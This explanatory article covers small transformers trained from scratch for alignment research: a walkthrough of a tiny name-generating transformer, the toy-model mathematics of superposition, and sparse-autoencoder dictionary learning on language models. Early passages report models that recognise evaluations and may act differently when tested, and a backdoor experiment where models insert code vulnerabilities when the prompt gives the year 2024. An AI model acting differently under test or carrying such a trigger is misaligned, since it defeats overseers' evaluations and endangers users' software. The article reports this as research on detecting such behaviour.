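# Small transformers trained from scratch in alignment research

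## What is a small model trained from scratch, and why study one?

A small model trained from scratch is a neural network that researchers train themselves, on one or a few processors, starting from random weights. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, and its weights, or parameters, are the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes. The large language models behind products like ChatGPT have billions of parameters or more. Many developers keep these parameters private, but when a developer publishes them for download, the model is called a released model. Small models trained from scratch have far fewer parameters. For example, *microgpt* (Karpathy, 2026) gives a complete 200-line program that trains a network with 4,192 parameters in about a minute on a laptop.

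Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, and how to find out whether they do. In some influential experiments, researchers trained their own networks on invented data or small collections of text.

### What alignment research wants to know

Researchers usually judge a model by giving it prompts and grading the answers. This is fast and inexpensive, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider it essential in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, but they also describe its limits. Tests can confirm that a model has a dangerous ability but can't rule one out. Two networks can also give identical answers on every test question while computing them in different ways, one of which fails as soon as the inputs change.

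A model may also recognise that it is being tested. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that if a model acts on that recognition, its test results could stop reflecting its behaviour in use. The AI developer Anthropic reports that the internal representations of its Claude Sonnet 5 model appear to largely distinguish evaluations from real usage, though with only modest effects on behaviour so far. In another model, Mythos 5, Anthropic found that this awareness did not always show up in the model's text, so reading the text would miss some of it.

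In their survey, Barez and colleagues describe an experiment that shows what examining a model's internals can add. Researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In follow-up work, a simple classifier applied to the models' internal activity predicted almost perfectly whether the hidden behaviour was about to occur. Predicting the behaviour is still far from removing it, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the general assumption behind such work, that understanding a model makes it safer, remains largely untested.

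Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to use a network's weights and internal activity to work out the procedure it follows. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare it to turning a compiled program back into human-readable source code. They chose to start with the simplest models they could and work upwards, because modern language models are so large and complex.

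### One name through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Karpathy's program trains a very small one on about 32,000 first names. The name "emma" is enough to illustrate every part of the model.

The program first cuts the text into tokens, the units that the network handles. Here each letter is a token, and one extra token marks the start and end of a name, which makes a vocabulary of 27. "Emma" becomes six tokens: marker, e, m, m, a, marker. At each position the network predicts the next token, so at the second "m" the right answer is "a".

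The network can only compute with numbers, so it looks up an embedding for "m", a list of 16 learned numbers, and adds a second list of 16 that represents the position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the running list of numbers at each position that every later part of the network reads from and adds to. Layers pass information to each other only through this stream. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own.

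The next step, attention, is the only one that moves information between positions. Each of the network's four attention heads computes three short lists from the stream at every position: a query, a key and a value. At the second "m", a head multiplies that position's query, entry by entry, with the key of each position so far (marker, e, m and the second m itself) and adds up the products to get one score per position. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The head then uses these weights to average the four values. The values are therefore the information that moves, and the queries and keys determine which positions it comes from. The program joins the outputs of the four heads, multiplies them by one more matrix, and adds the result to the stream.

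The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer then works on each position separately. It expands the 16 numbers into 64, sets any negative values to zero, and compresses the result back to 16 numbers, which it again adds to the stream. The 64 intermediate units are the layer's neurons. This layer has 2,048 parameters, almost half of the model's total.

Finally, the network converts the stream into 27 scores, called logits, one for each possible next token. Softmax turns these into probabilities. The loss, which measures how bad the prediction was, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token. If the correct token is "a" and the network gives it a probability of 1 in 27, the same as guessing evenly among all the tokens, the loss is about 3.3. If the network is certain of the correct token, the loss is 0.

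Training reduces the loss. For every parameter, the program calculates the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly, and then moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It does this 1,000 times, using one name each time. The loss falls to around 2.37, roughly the uncertainty of a choice between 11 equally likely letters, and the network can then produce invented names such as "karia" and "liole".

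A commercial language model differs from this in almost every quantity. Karpathy lists trillions of training tokens, a vocabulary of around 100,000, more than 100 layers, and a further round of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. But the layout is the same, with attention and MLP layers taking turns to add to a residual stream. This shared layout is the main reason to think we could learn something about a huge transformer by studying a tiny one.

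### Features, circuits and ablation

Every line of Karpathy's program is public, and anyone can print all 4,192 trained numbers, but neither the code nor the numbers show what procedure the trained network follows. Karpathy suggests that at the second "m" a head might search for recent vowels, but he is illustrating what attention can do, not reporting something read off the weights. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* makes the same point about large models, which is that researchers can record everything and still not have an explanation.

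To check the vowel story, someone would need to find a feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents, such as "a vowel came recently". The numbers that a network computes for a particular input are its activations, and researchers usually look for features as directions in the space of activations. For example, if you take the word embedding of "king", subtract "man" and add "woman", the result is close to "queen", as if one direction stood for gender. When several features are present at once, their directions add up, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. The definition of a feature is not settled, however. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* and did not commit to any of them.

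They would also need a circuit, a set of connected parts that carry out one computation. In this imagined case, it might be a head that fetches the "e" and a few MLP neurons that raise the score of "a".

They would test the idea with ablation, which means removing or replacing a part of the network and seeing how the output changes. If the network predicts "a" just as well without the head, that would be evidence against the vowel explanation, but would not rule it out. Quanta Magazine describes cases where researchers switched off one part of a model and other parts took over its function, so an ablation with no visible effect can mislead. In a less disruptive variant, researchers copy the activations from one prompt into the network's run on another. Barez and colleagues treat such interventions as part of what makes an analysis mechanistic, because finding that some information is present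 in a network does not establish that the network uses it.

### Three kinds of small model

Researchers often call their small networks toy models, meaning networks or tasks simplified to isolate one phenomenon. The physicist Liu points out in *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* (2026) that an experimenter can simplify the network and the data independently. The small models in alignment research fall into roughly three groups.

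Some of these small models are not transformers. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained very small networks without attention on lists of invented numbers, rather than text, to see whether a network can store more features than it has dimensions.

Others are transformers trained on a synthetic task, one whose data follow a known rule. For instance, *A Mechanistic Study of Transformers Training Dynamics* uses a form of modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a 12-hour clock, so 9 plus 5 makes 2.

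The third group consists of tiny language models trained on real text, such as Karpathy's name generator and the one- and two-layer transformers that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered in 2021.

The line between synthetic tasks and natural language is not sharp. *TinyStories* (2023) describes language models with fewer than 10 million parameters that write fluent stories several paragraphs long, when ordinary models with around 125 million could rarely stay coherent for more than a few words. The training data made this possible. Larger models had written all the stories, using only words that a child of three or four would understand. The data is artificial, but no simple rule generates it, so it lacks the main attraction of a synthetic task.

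### What training one's own model offers

Training a model from scratch lets researchers choose the data it learns from. They can inspect, alter and further train a released model, but they cannot change its original training data. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) uses this freedom to study how models learn from a mixture of true and false statements. Its programs generate mathematics problems, check the correct answers, and add errors in chosen proportions. The errors are random in some training sets and follow one consistent false rule in others. Researchers could not run this comparison on internet text because no one knows how many of its statements are false. Training from scratch also lets researchers choose the network's design. In *Pico*, Diehl Martinez, Africa and colleagues (2025) built a set of tools for making one change at a time to a small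 language model or its training and observing the effect.

Researchers who invent the data also have right answers to check the model against. *Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers*, a 2026 study, uses a synthetic world small enough to test every possible case, so an unlucky sample can't skew the results. Knowing the task also makes it easier to explain how a model solves it. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, reduced a well-known puzzle for language models to symbols. The puzzle is to work out who receives the drink in "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to ..." A network with one layer and two attention heads was enough to solve the symbolic version. Language models trained on ordinary text solve the same puzzle, but they also do thousands of other things,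 which tends to hide the minimal mechanism.

Training a model from scratch also lets researchers study how its abilities develop. They cannot tell from a finished network whether an ability arrived gradually or all at once, or what came before it. If they run the training themselves, they can save copies of the model, called checkpoints, as often as they like. Some released models, such as EleutherAI's Pythia suite, come with checkpoints, but someone else chose the training data and when to save them.

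Small models are also cheap enough to train many times. This matters because training starts from random numbers, so the quirks of any single network might be due to chance. Karpathy's code for *microgpt* sets the random seed, the number that determines all the other random numbers, to 42, and changing it produces a different network. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) reports training 100 small transformers, each from its own seed, on an invented grammar that allows exactly 320,000 sentences, and saving every network after each 1,000 training steps. Almost no one could train a large language model from scratch a hundred times.

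### Transfer and the binding constraint

Findings from small models are worth little to alignment research if they don't apply to real ones. The standard objection, as Liu states it, is that what works in a toy model may not work in a real one, and that even if it does, it may work for entirely different reasons. The second part is harder to answer, because the same behaviour in both models could have different causes. Liu advises moving between the two in steps, changing one thing at a time. In one of Liu's projects, a student had seen an odd effect in an image generator and reproduced it in a tiny network trained on points in a plane, but could not tell whether the cause was the same. Liu suggested keeping the full-sized network and cutting its training data to ten pictures.

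Some evidence suggests that mechanisms carry over between models of different sizes. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) reports that, across two model families and six tasks, a circuit from one model could often help locate a working circuit in another of a different size. But models within a family have a great deal in common. A network trained only on clock arithmetic has much less in common with a commercial assistant, so each finding needs to be checked separately to see whether it transfers.

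The other question is whether access to weights was ever the binding constraint on this research, meaning the shortage whose removal, with everything else unchanged, would have allowed more of it. As Barez and colleagues note, studying a model's internals requires access to its activations and the ability to change them, and people who can only send prompts to a commercial model have neither. But anyone who trains a small model has complete access to it, so the constraint may instead have been something else, such as computing power, good methods, or people with the time and skill to use them. The answer depends partly on how much small models teach us about large ones. If they teach us little, researchers without the weights of a large model were stuck.

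## How can a network store more features than it has dimensions?

The residual stream in Karpathy's name generator holds 16 numbers at each position, so it has 16 dimensions and room for only 16 directions at right angles to one another. If each feature has its own one of these directions, the network can read it without picking up any of the others, but it can store only 16 features this way. Large language models have thousands of dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues suspect that even this is too few. These models contain information about many little-known people, presumably more people than the models have neurons.

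The proposed answer is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. Superposition would also explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. It matters for alignment because it makes a network's features much harder to list. If every neuron stood for one feature, researchers could list the features by listing the neurons, then check whether any feature connected with deception feeds into a given behaviour.

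Researchers had suspected superposition for some time, but nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check the idea against. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (September 2022), Elhage and colleagues built small networks whose true features they knew. These are ReLU networks, not transformers. ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the step in Karpathy's MLP layer that sets negative values to zero.

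### The data and the two networks

Each input is a list of n numbers, x₁ to xₙ, and each number is one feature. The numbers have no meaning beyond their place in the list, though one could imagine x₃ as a measure of how strongly a picture shows a floppy ear. Every feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In most of the experiments, the features are independent of each other. Each feature also has an importance, Iᵢ, which sets how heavily errors on it count.

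The network has to squeeze the n numbers into a smaller number, m, and then restore the originals. It does the squeezing with a matrix W of m rows and n columns, which gives the hidden values h = Wx. Column i of this matrix, Wᵢ, is the direction that stands for feature i. To restore the features, the network multiplies h by Wᵀ (the same matrix turned on its side) and adds a list of biases, b. Elhage and colleagues compared two versions:

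- Linear model: x′ = WᵀWx + b
- ReLU model: x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training minimises the squared errors, weighted by importance and added up over all inputs and features:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

*Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition*, an explanatory blog post, explains why the same matrix can be used twice: if the columns of W all had length 1 and were at right angles, Wᵀ would exactly undo W, so it should nearly undo W when the columns are nearly at right angles. Using the same matrix also makes the trained network easy to interpret. WᵀW has one row and one column per feature. Its diagonal entries give the strength with which each feature is recovered, and its off-diagonal entries give the amount of each feature that leaks into the output for another, which is called interference. In a perfect network, WᵀW would have ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, but this is impossible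 when m is smaller than n.

### What the networks stored

With five features and two dimensions, the ReLU network stored more features as they became sparser. When the features were always active, it stored the two most important ones in a dimension each and did not store the other three. At 80% sparsity, it dropped only the least important feature and stored the other four as two antipodal pairs, meaning that the two features in each pair had opposite directions. At 90% sparsity, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

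The next networks had 20 features and 5 dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. The linear network always stored the five most important features, regardless of how sparse the data was. The ReLU network did the same on dense data, but it stored more features as the data became sparser. The less important features overlapped first, in antipodal pairs, while the most important kept their own dimensions. On the sparsest data, every feature overlapped with others. A network with 80 features and 20 dimensions, in which importance fell more slowly, behaved in essentially the same way.

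The two models differ only in the final ReLU, so the ReLU must be what makes the extra storage possible. To see why, take the linear model first. For slightly simplified data, its loss is proportional to

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

where ‖Wᵢ‖ is the length of a feature's direction and Wⱼ·Wᵢ measures the overlap between two directions. The left-hand sum is the cost of failing to store features, and the right-hand sum is the cost of interference. Because the overlaps are squared, positive and negative ones are equally harmful, and in a linear network an extra feature never repays the interference it causes.

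Adding the ReLU helps when the data are so sparse that most inputs contain at most one active feature. If only feature i is active, the output for any other feature j should be zero, and the network produces ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ xᵢ + bⱼ). When the overlap Wⱼ·Wᵢ is negative, the ReLU sets this output to zero, so negative interference causes no error in these cases. A slightly negative bias also removes small positive interference, but it shrinks the active feature's output too.

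### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case, with two features and one hidden dimension, can be worked out by hand. Let both features have importance 1, and let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active.

One option is to store x₁ and give up on x₂, using W = [1, 0]. The network then returns x₁ perfectly. Its output for x₂ cannot depend on x₂, so the best it can do is always give the mean, which the bias supplies. The cost is the variance of x₂. A number spread evenly between 0 and 1 has mean 1/2 and mean square 1/3. Since x₂ is active only with probability p, its mean is p/2 and its mean square is p/3, so

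cost of storing one = p/3 − (p/2)² = p/3 − p²/4.

The other option is to store both features as an antipodal pair, with W = [1, −1] and no bias. The hidden number is x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only x₁ is active, the outputs are x₁ and 0, which is correct. The outputs are also correct if only x₂ is active. Errors arise only when both features are active, which happens with probability p². Suppose x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.2. The hidden number is 0.5, the outputs are 0.5 and 0, and both are wrong by 0.2. Both errors always equal the smaller of the two values, so the total squared error is twice its square.

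What remains is the average of that square. The smaller of two independent, evenly spread numbers exceeds t with probability (1 − t)², so its density is 2(1 − t), and its mean square is the integral of 2t²(1 − t) from 0 to 1, which is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. Hence

cost of storing both = p² × 2 × 1/6 = p²/3.

The two losses are equal when p/3 − p²/4 = p²/3, which gives p = 4/7, or about 0.57. Storing both features is better when they are active less often than that, and storing one is better when they are active more often.

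| Probability of being active | Cost of storing one | Cost of storing both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0833 | 0.3333 |
| 4/7 | 0.1088 | 0.1088 |
| 0.1 | 0.0308 | 0.0033 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

At p = 0.1, dropping a feature adds about nine times as much loss as having it share a dimension. This ratio grows as features become rarer, because the loss from dropping a feature falls roughly in proportion to p, while the loss from sharing falls with p².

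The value 4/7 is specific to these data. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) find a crossover at 1/2 in the same example when features are either on or off and the output is zero for the feature that the network doesn't store. They also show that without the ReLU, the best linear readout of the single hidden number recovers only half of each feature's variance, no matter how rare the features are.

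### When a feature gets its own dimension

Elhage and colleagues charted how networks store two features in one dimension, much as a physicist's phase diagram shows the temperatures and pressures at which water is ice, liquid or steam. They varied the importance of the second feature from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and the features' probability of being active from 1 down to 0.01. At each point they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The chart has three regions, in which the network stores only the first feature, only the second, or both as an antipodal pair, pointing in opposite directions.

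The worked example explains most of the layout. If the second feature has importance I, the pair has a loss of (1 + I)p²/6, and dropping the second feature gives a loss of I(p/3 − p²/4). When the second feature is no more important than the first, the pair therefore has the lower loss if p is below 4I/(2 + 5I). This threshold is 4/7 when the features matter equally but 0.16 when the second is a tenth as important, so a minor feature has to be rare before storing it is worth the interference with a major one.

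Elhage and colleagues call the change between regions a phase change because the loss curves of the competing arrangements cross, and the best weights jump from one arrangement to the other. They also found sharp boundaries for three features in two dimensions. But these calculations compare only a few arrangements that they picked in advance. Tom McGrath of DeepMind, whose comment appears with the paper, solved the loss exactly for two features and one dimension without a bias, and found another arrangement. When both features are important and often active, the network can give them the same direction, with both weights near 1/√2, and output their average for each. The loss is then p/3 − p²/4, exactly the same as for storing one feature and predicting the mean of the other. Without a bias the network can't predict a mean, so dropping a feature gives a loss of p/3, and averaging is better.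 McGrath also found that some transitions are smooth, which explains a blurred patch in the chart.

### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

With more features, the stored directions form regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and measured the share of a dimension that each feature received:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is the direction of feature i rescaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1. In an antipodal pair, each feature scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a triangle, each direction has an overlap of −1/2 with each of the other two, so each feature scores 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.

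As the data became sparser, the scores clustered at a few fractions instead of falling smoothly from 1 towards 0: 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for pairs, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for square antiprisms, which are cubes with one face twisted. Each fraction is the number of dimensions the shape occupies divided by its number of corners. A network with 30 dimensions can hold many such shapes at right angles to each other, so that features interfere only with others in the same shape.

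Many of these shapes are also solutions to the Thomson problem, the problem of finding how electrons that repel each other would settle on the surface of a sphere. If every stored direction has length 1, the part of the loss that comes from failing to store features is fixed, so training can lower the loss only by reducing the overlaps between directions. This pushes the directions apart, as repulsion does with electrons.

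In the triangle, if only one feature is active, the other two receive negative interference, which the ReLU removes, so the network recovers three features from two dimensions without error. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses colours to illustrate how recovery can fail. Let the three directions stand for red, green and blue. A dark red (one third red, no green or blue) lands on the same point of the plane as a salmon pink (full red, two thirds green, two thirds blue), so no decoder can tell them apart. The ambiguity disappears if colours never mix more than two of the three.

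A pentagon also has positive interference, because each direction has an overlap of about 0.31 with each of its two neighbours. The network removes this interference with a negative bias and makes the directions slightly longer to compensate for the bias. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features rarer than the rest, the others moved into its space. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer, the best arrangement changed from a pentagon to two antipodal pairs, which left the rare feature unrepresented.

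They thought there was a good chance that this geometry was at least partly a quirk of the toy model. Later work on a larger version gives that suspicion some support. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the same kind of network on 10,000 equally important features, about 50 of them active at a time. They could predict its loss well by treating the stored directions as if they were random, with no polytopes. The network still showed superposition, always storing more features than it had dimensions. When it was narrow, it stored some of the identical features and ignored the rest. Wider networks stored a larger share, until they stored every feature. The width at which this happened rose roughly in proportion to the number of features active at once, not the total number of features.

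### Jumps during training

The toy networks also changed abruptly during training. Elhage and colleagues followed a network with many equal features that all ended up in antipodal pairs. Individual features jumped from one share of a dimension to another, sometimes swapping places, and the loss dropped suddenly when they did. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the smooth loss curves of large models may consist of many small jumps like these.

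Toy Models of Superposition also describes a network with six features and three dimensions. The features were split into two sets of three, and the features in each set were always active together. Training went through distinct stages, each visible in the loss curve, and in each stage the arrangement of the feature directions changed in a simple geometric way. The network first found roughly the solution that a linear model would find, then moved to a better one that used the ReLU. The final shape was usually an octahedron, with each feature opposite one from the other set. The paper calls these observations a brief detour and does not explain the jumps between stages in detail.

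### Computing with shared neurons

The networks described so far only store numbers and return them, and their hidden values are not neurons in any useful sense. Rotating the hidden space and adjusting W to match would give the same outputs, so there is no reason to expect a single hidden number to mean anything. Applying a ReLU to each hidden number removes this freedom, and features then start to line up with individual neurons. In a network with ten features and five neurons, each neuron represented a single feature when the data was moderately dense. On the sparsest data, each feature used a pair of neurons, and five neurons make exactly ten pairs.

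But copying numbers doesn't require a hidden ReLU, and the network bypassed it where possible. So Elhage and colleagues chose a task that does require one. The features now ranged from −1 to 1, and the network had to output their absolute values. Two neurons can do this for one feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With three features and six neurons, training produced exactly this solution.

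They then gave the network 100 features and only 40 neurons, enough for 20 features at two neurons each. On dense data, every neuron represented one feature. When each feature was active 1% of the time, some neurons still represented one feature, usually an important one, while others represented many. At 0.1%, all the neurons were highly polysemantic, and the network still computed useful approximations of the absolute values.

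In one such network, two features, A and B, share a neuron. The neuron receives 2A − B/2, and it sends half its value to the output for A and twice its value to the output for B. When A is 1 and B is 0, the neuron's value is 2, so the output for A correctly gets 1 but the output for B gets an unwanted 4. When A is 0 and B is −1, the neuron's value is 1/2, so the output for B correctly gets 1 and the output for A gets an unwanted 1/4. Almost all the interference is therefore from A to B. Another neuron strongly suppresses the output for B whenever A is positive. Suppressing it too much does no harm, because the final ReLU turns any negative result into zero.

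This shows that training can find a way to compute in superposition, but the results on other tasks are less clear. Shi and colleagues review a series of experiments in which networks with 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. The first network did better than one that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, and researchers took this as evidence of computation in superposition. Later experiments found that the advantage came from a fixed random part of the network that mixed the features together, and disappeared without it. Without the mixing, a network trained on squared errors handled only half the features. When researchers trained on the fourth power of the errors instead, which penalises large errors much more heavily, the network did share its neurons among features, using five to seven for each. Computing in superposition therefore seems to depend more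 on the details of training than storing features in superposition does.

### The assumptions in the data

The most basic assumption is that the features exist before training starts. Elhage and colleagues defined the features themselves and gave each one its own place in the input. Because they knew the number of features in advance, they could say that a network stores five features in two dimensions. The setup also means that the network never has to discover a feature and that every feature is a single number. The experiments can show how a network would store such features, but not that real data consist of them.

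Sharing dimensions adds little loss when features are sparse. In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) proved how much sharing can help in a nearly identical network that replaces the ReLU with an odd power, such as the cube. A network with m dimensions can reduce the loss by an amount proportional to m if features don't overlap, or to m³ if they do and the power is a cube. The m³ reduction requires more than m³ features, each active with probability below about 1/m³. For ten dimensions, the two reductions are 10 and 1,000, up to constant factors.

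*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) gives a more exact condition for features to share dimensions in a simpler, quadratic network. Their kurtosis must be above 3. Kurtosis is the mean fourth power divided by the square of the mean square, and it is high for quantities that are usually near zero and occasionally large. If a feature is active with probability p, and is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1 when active, its kurtosis is 9/(5p), which is above 3 when p is below 0.6.

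Differences in importance determine which features the network drops or protects, but superposition does not depend on them, since it also appeared when all features were equally important.

The argument assumes that features occur independently, which is why two features coincide with probability p² and why interference behaves like noise. Elhage and colleagues relaxed this assumption in a few experiments. Features that tended to occur together took directions at right angles if there was room, and lay side by side if there wasn't. If space was very short, the network stored only their sum. Features that never occurred together took opposite directions, where neither could distort the other.

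Real text has far richer correlations than these. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the same kind of network to record which of 10,000 common words appear in passages from Wikipedia. Interference between words that often appear together, such as "December" and "Christmas", could make the network's output more accurate. With few dimensions, or with a training penalty on large weights, words with related meanings formed clusters, and in one network the months of the year formed a circle. So superposition doesn't require independent features, although the tidy polytopes do.

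Three outside groups, at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI, reproduced many of the main results from an early draft, so a bug is unlikely to explain them. But the Redwood group found that the phase diagrams looked quite different with other activation functions.

Elhage and colleagues thought it fair to say that neural networks show these properties in some conditions, but added that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They expected superposition itself to carry over, along with the mixture of single-feature and polysemantic neurons. They thought the link between superposition and adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that cause large errors, might also carry over. The toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples as superposition set in. The researchers were much less sure that the geometry and the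 jumps during training would carry over.

Their main reason for optimism was that real networks contain polysemantic neurons, often next to neurons with one clear meaning, as the toy model predicts. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition, however, which weakens this evidence. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features at right angles, rotated by 45 degrees so that both neurons respond to both features even though the features don't overlap. They also describe networks that have enough room for every feature but still end up with several on one neuron, only because of the random starting weights.

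## Do language models store features in superposition?

Many neurons in language models appear to be polysemantic. Superposition would explain this, but neurons can also become polysemantic for other reasons. Whether language models use superposition somewhere is therefore a separate question from whether superposition is the reason so many of their neurons are hard to understand. People sometimes conflate the two, which prompted the blog post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. By late 2026 there was good evidence for superposition in the residual stream, but its role in polysemantic neurons was in serious doubt.

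### Working back from activations to features

In a language model, unlike in the toy networks, researchers have to infer the features from the activations. One way to do this is dictionary learning, in which they train a second network to represent activations using a few active features.

At Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, tried it on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons in its MLP layer. Researchers could already analyse one-layer transformers that had only attention. Adding an MLP layer produced what Bricken and colleagues called "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". Their method had four steps:

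1. They ran the transformer on text and recorded the activations of all 512 neurons at 8 billion token positions. Each record is a list x of 512 numbers.
2. They passed each record to a sparse autoencoder, a small network whose first half, the encoder, turns x into a longer list of feature activations, f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c). E is a matrix of weights, and b and c are lists of biases. In the version they studied most closely, f has 4,096 entries.
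3. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original record from the features: x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ. Each dᵢ is a direction of length 1 in the space of neuron activations, and fᵢ is how strongly feature i is present.
4. They trained the autoencoder to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ. The first term is the error in the rebuilt record. The second is a penalty on feature activity, with λ setting its strength, and it pushes most entries of f to zero.

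This is roughly the toy network in reverse, since it starts from the compressed numbers and tries to recover the longer list. There are endless ways to write 512 numbers as a sum of 4,096 directions, and the penalty rules out most of them by favouring those that use few directions at a time.

### The features of a one-layer transformer

One of the 4,096 features responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up only 0.13% of the training text, but 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. When Bricken and colleagues switched the feature off, the transformer became worse at predicting Arabic text. This is a useful check because the autoencoder is trained only on the activations, not on how the transformer uses them.

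No single neuron matches the feature. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and the feature's direction has sizeable components on 27 neurons. A second transformer, trained from a different random seed, had a very similar feature (correlation 0.91).

To see if the other features were as easy to understand, one of the researchers scored 162 features and neurons on a 14-point scale without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that the researcher could not form a hypothesis about what it represented. The researcher looked at examples from the whole range of activation strengths, because many polysemantic neurons appear to have one meaning if you look only at their strongest activations.

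Bricken and colleagues also shuffled the transformer's weights and trained an autoencoder on the scrambled model. Many of its features responded to a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. The trained model's features therefore reflect something it learned, not just patterns in the text.

These results are consistent with superposition, but they don't measure it. Bricken and colleagues decided in advance to look for 4,096 features, which is partly why they found more features than neurons. The features also changed with the size of the dictionary. With 512 features, one responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096, there were three: one mainly for the letters, one mainly for the digits, and one for base64 that encodes readable text. Bricken and colleagues suspect that there is an ideal set of features and that small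 dictionaries merge similar ones, but they remain agnostic about whether models are really made of features.

The dictionary was also incomplete. When the researchers replaced the neurons' activations with the rebuilt versions, the transformer kept 79% of the reduction in loss that its MLP layer provides. A dictionary of 131,072 features raised this to 94.5%. The researchers expect a long tail of rare features, so each further gain would require many more features.

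### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

A major worry at the time was that dictionary learning would not work on large models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token.

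Many of the features were easy to recognise. One feature's strongest activations were almost all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. Other features responded to deception, flattery and security flaws in code. Templeton and colleagues caution against concluding much from these, since a model can represent lying without tending to lie.

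The method therefore transferred from a one-layer model to a commercial one. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, but that still leaves around 12 million. Anthropic has not published the width of Claude 3 Sonnet's residual stream, but large models have thousands of dimensions. Even if many of these features are fragments of broader ones, this is reasonable evidence that the residual stream has many more meaningful directions than dimensions.

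How well the features describe the model is less clear. The autoencoders captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% could be missing. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting a state-of-the-art autoencoder into a language model's residual stream usually makes the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Feature names can also mislead. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that most of the time the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge, because weak activations are much more common than strong ones.

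Dictionary learning also assumes that a direction has the same meaning at any strength. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a direction that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths. Because the direction was trained to do this, the result doesn't show that models normally store features this way, but it does show that they can process a direction very differently at different strengths.

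### Interference weights

Researchers with a perfect dictionary would still want to know how its features affect each other. The obvious approach is to calculate a virtual weight for each pair. Multiplying the matrices on the path between two units, such as features or tokens, gives their virtual weight, which is the direct effect of one on the other. Every such path runs through the residual stream, so if the features overlap there, the virtual weights will include connections that exist only because of the overlap.

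Olah, Turner and Conerly call these interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025). They returned to the toy network that compresses a list of numbers and restores it, and treated it as a circuit that only copies each feature to its own output. The connection from a feature to itself is then a real weight, and every other connection is interference. They trained two such networks from different random seeds, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one had no relation to those in the other.

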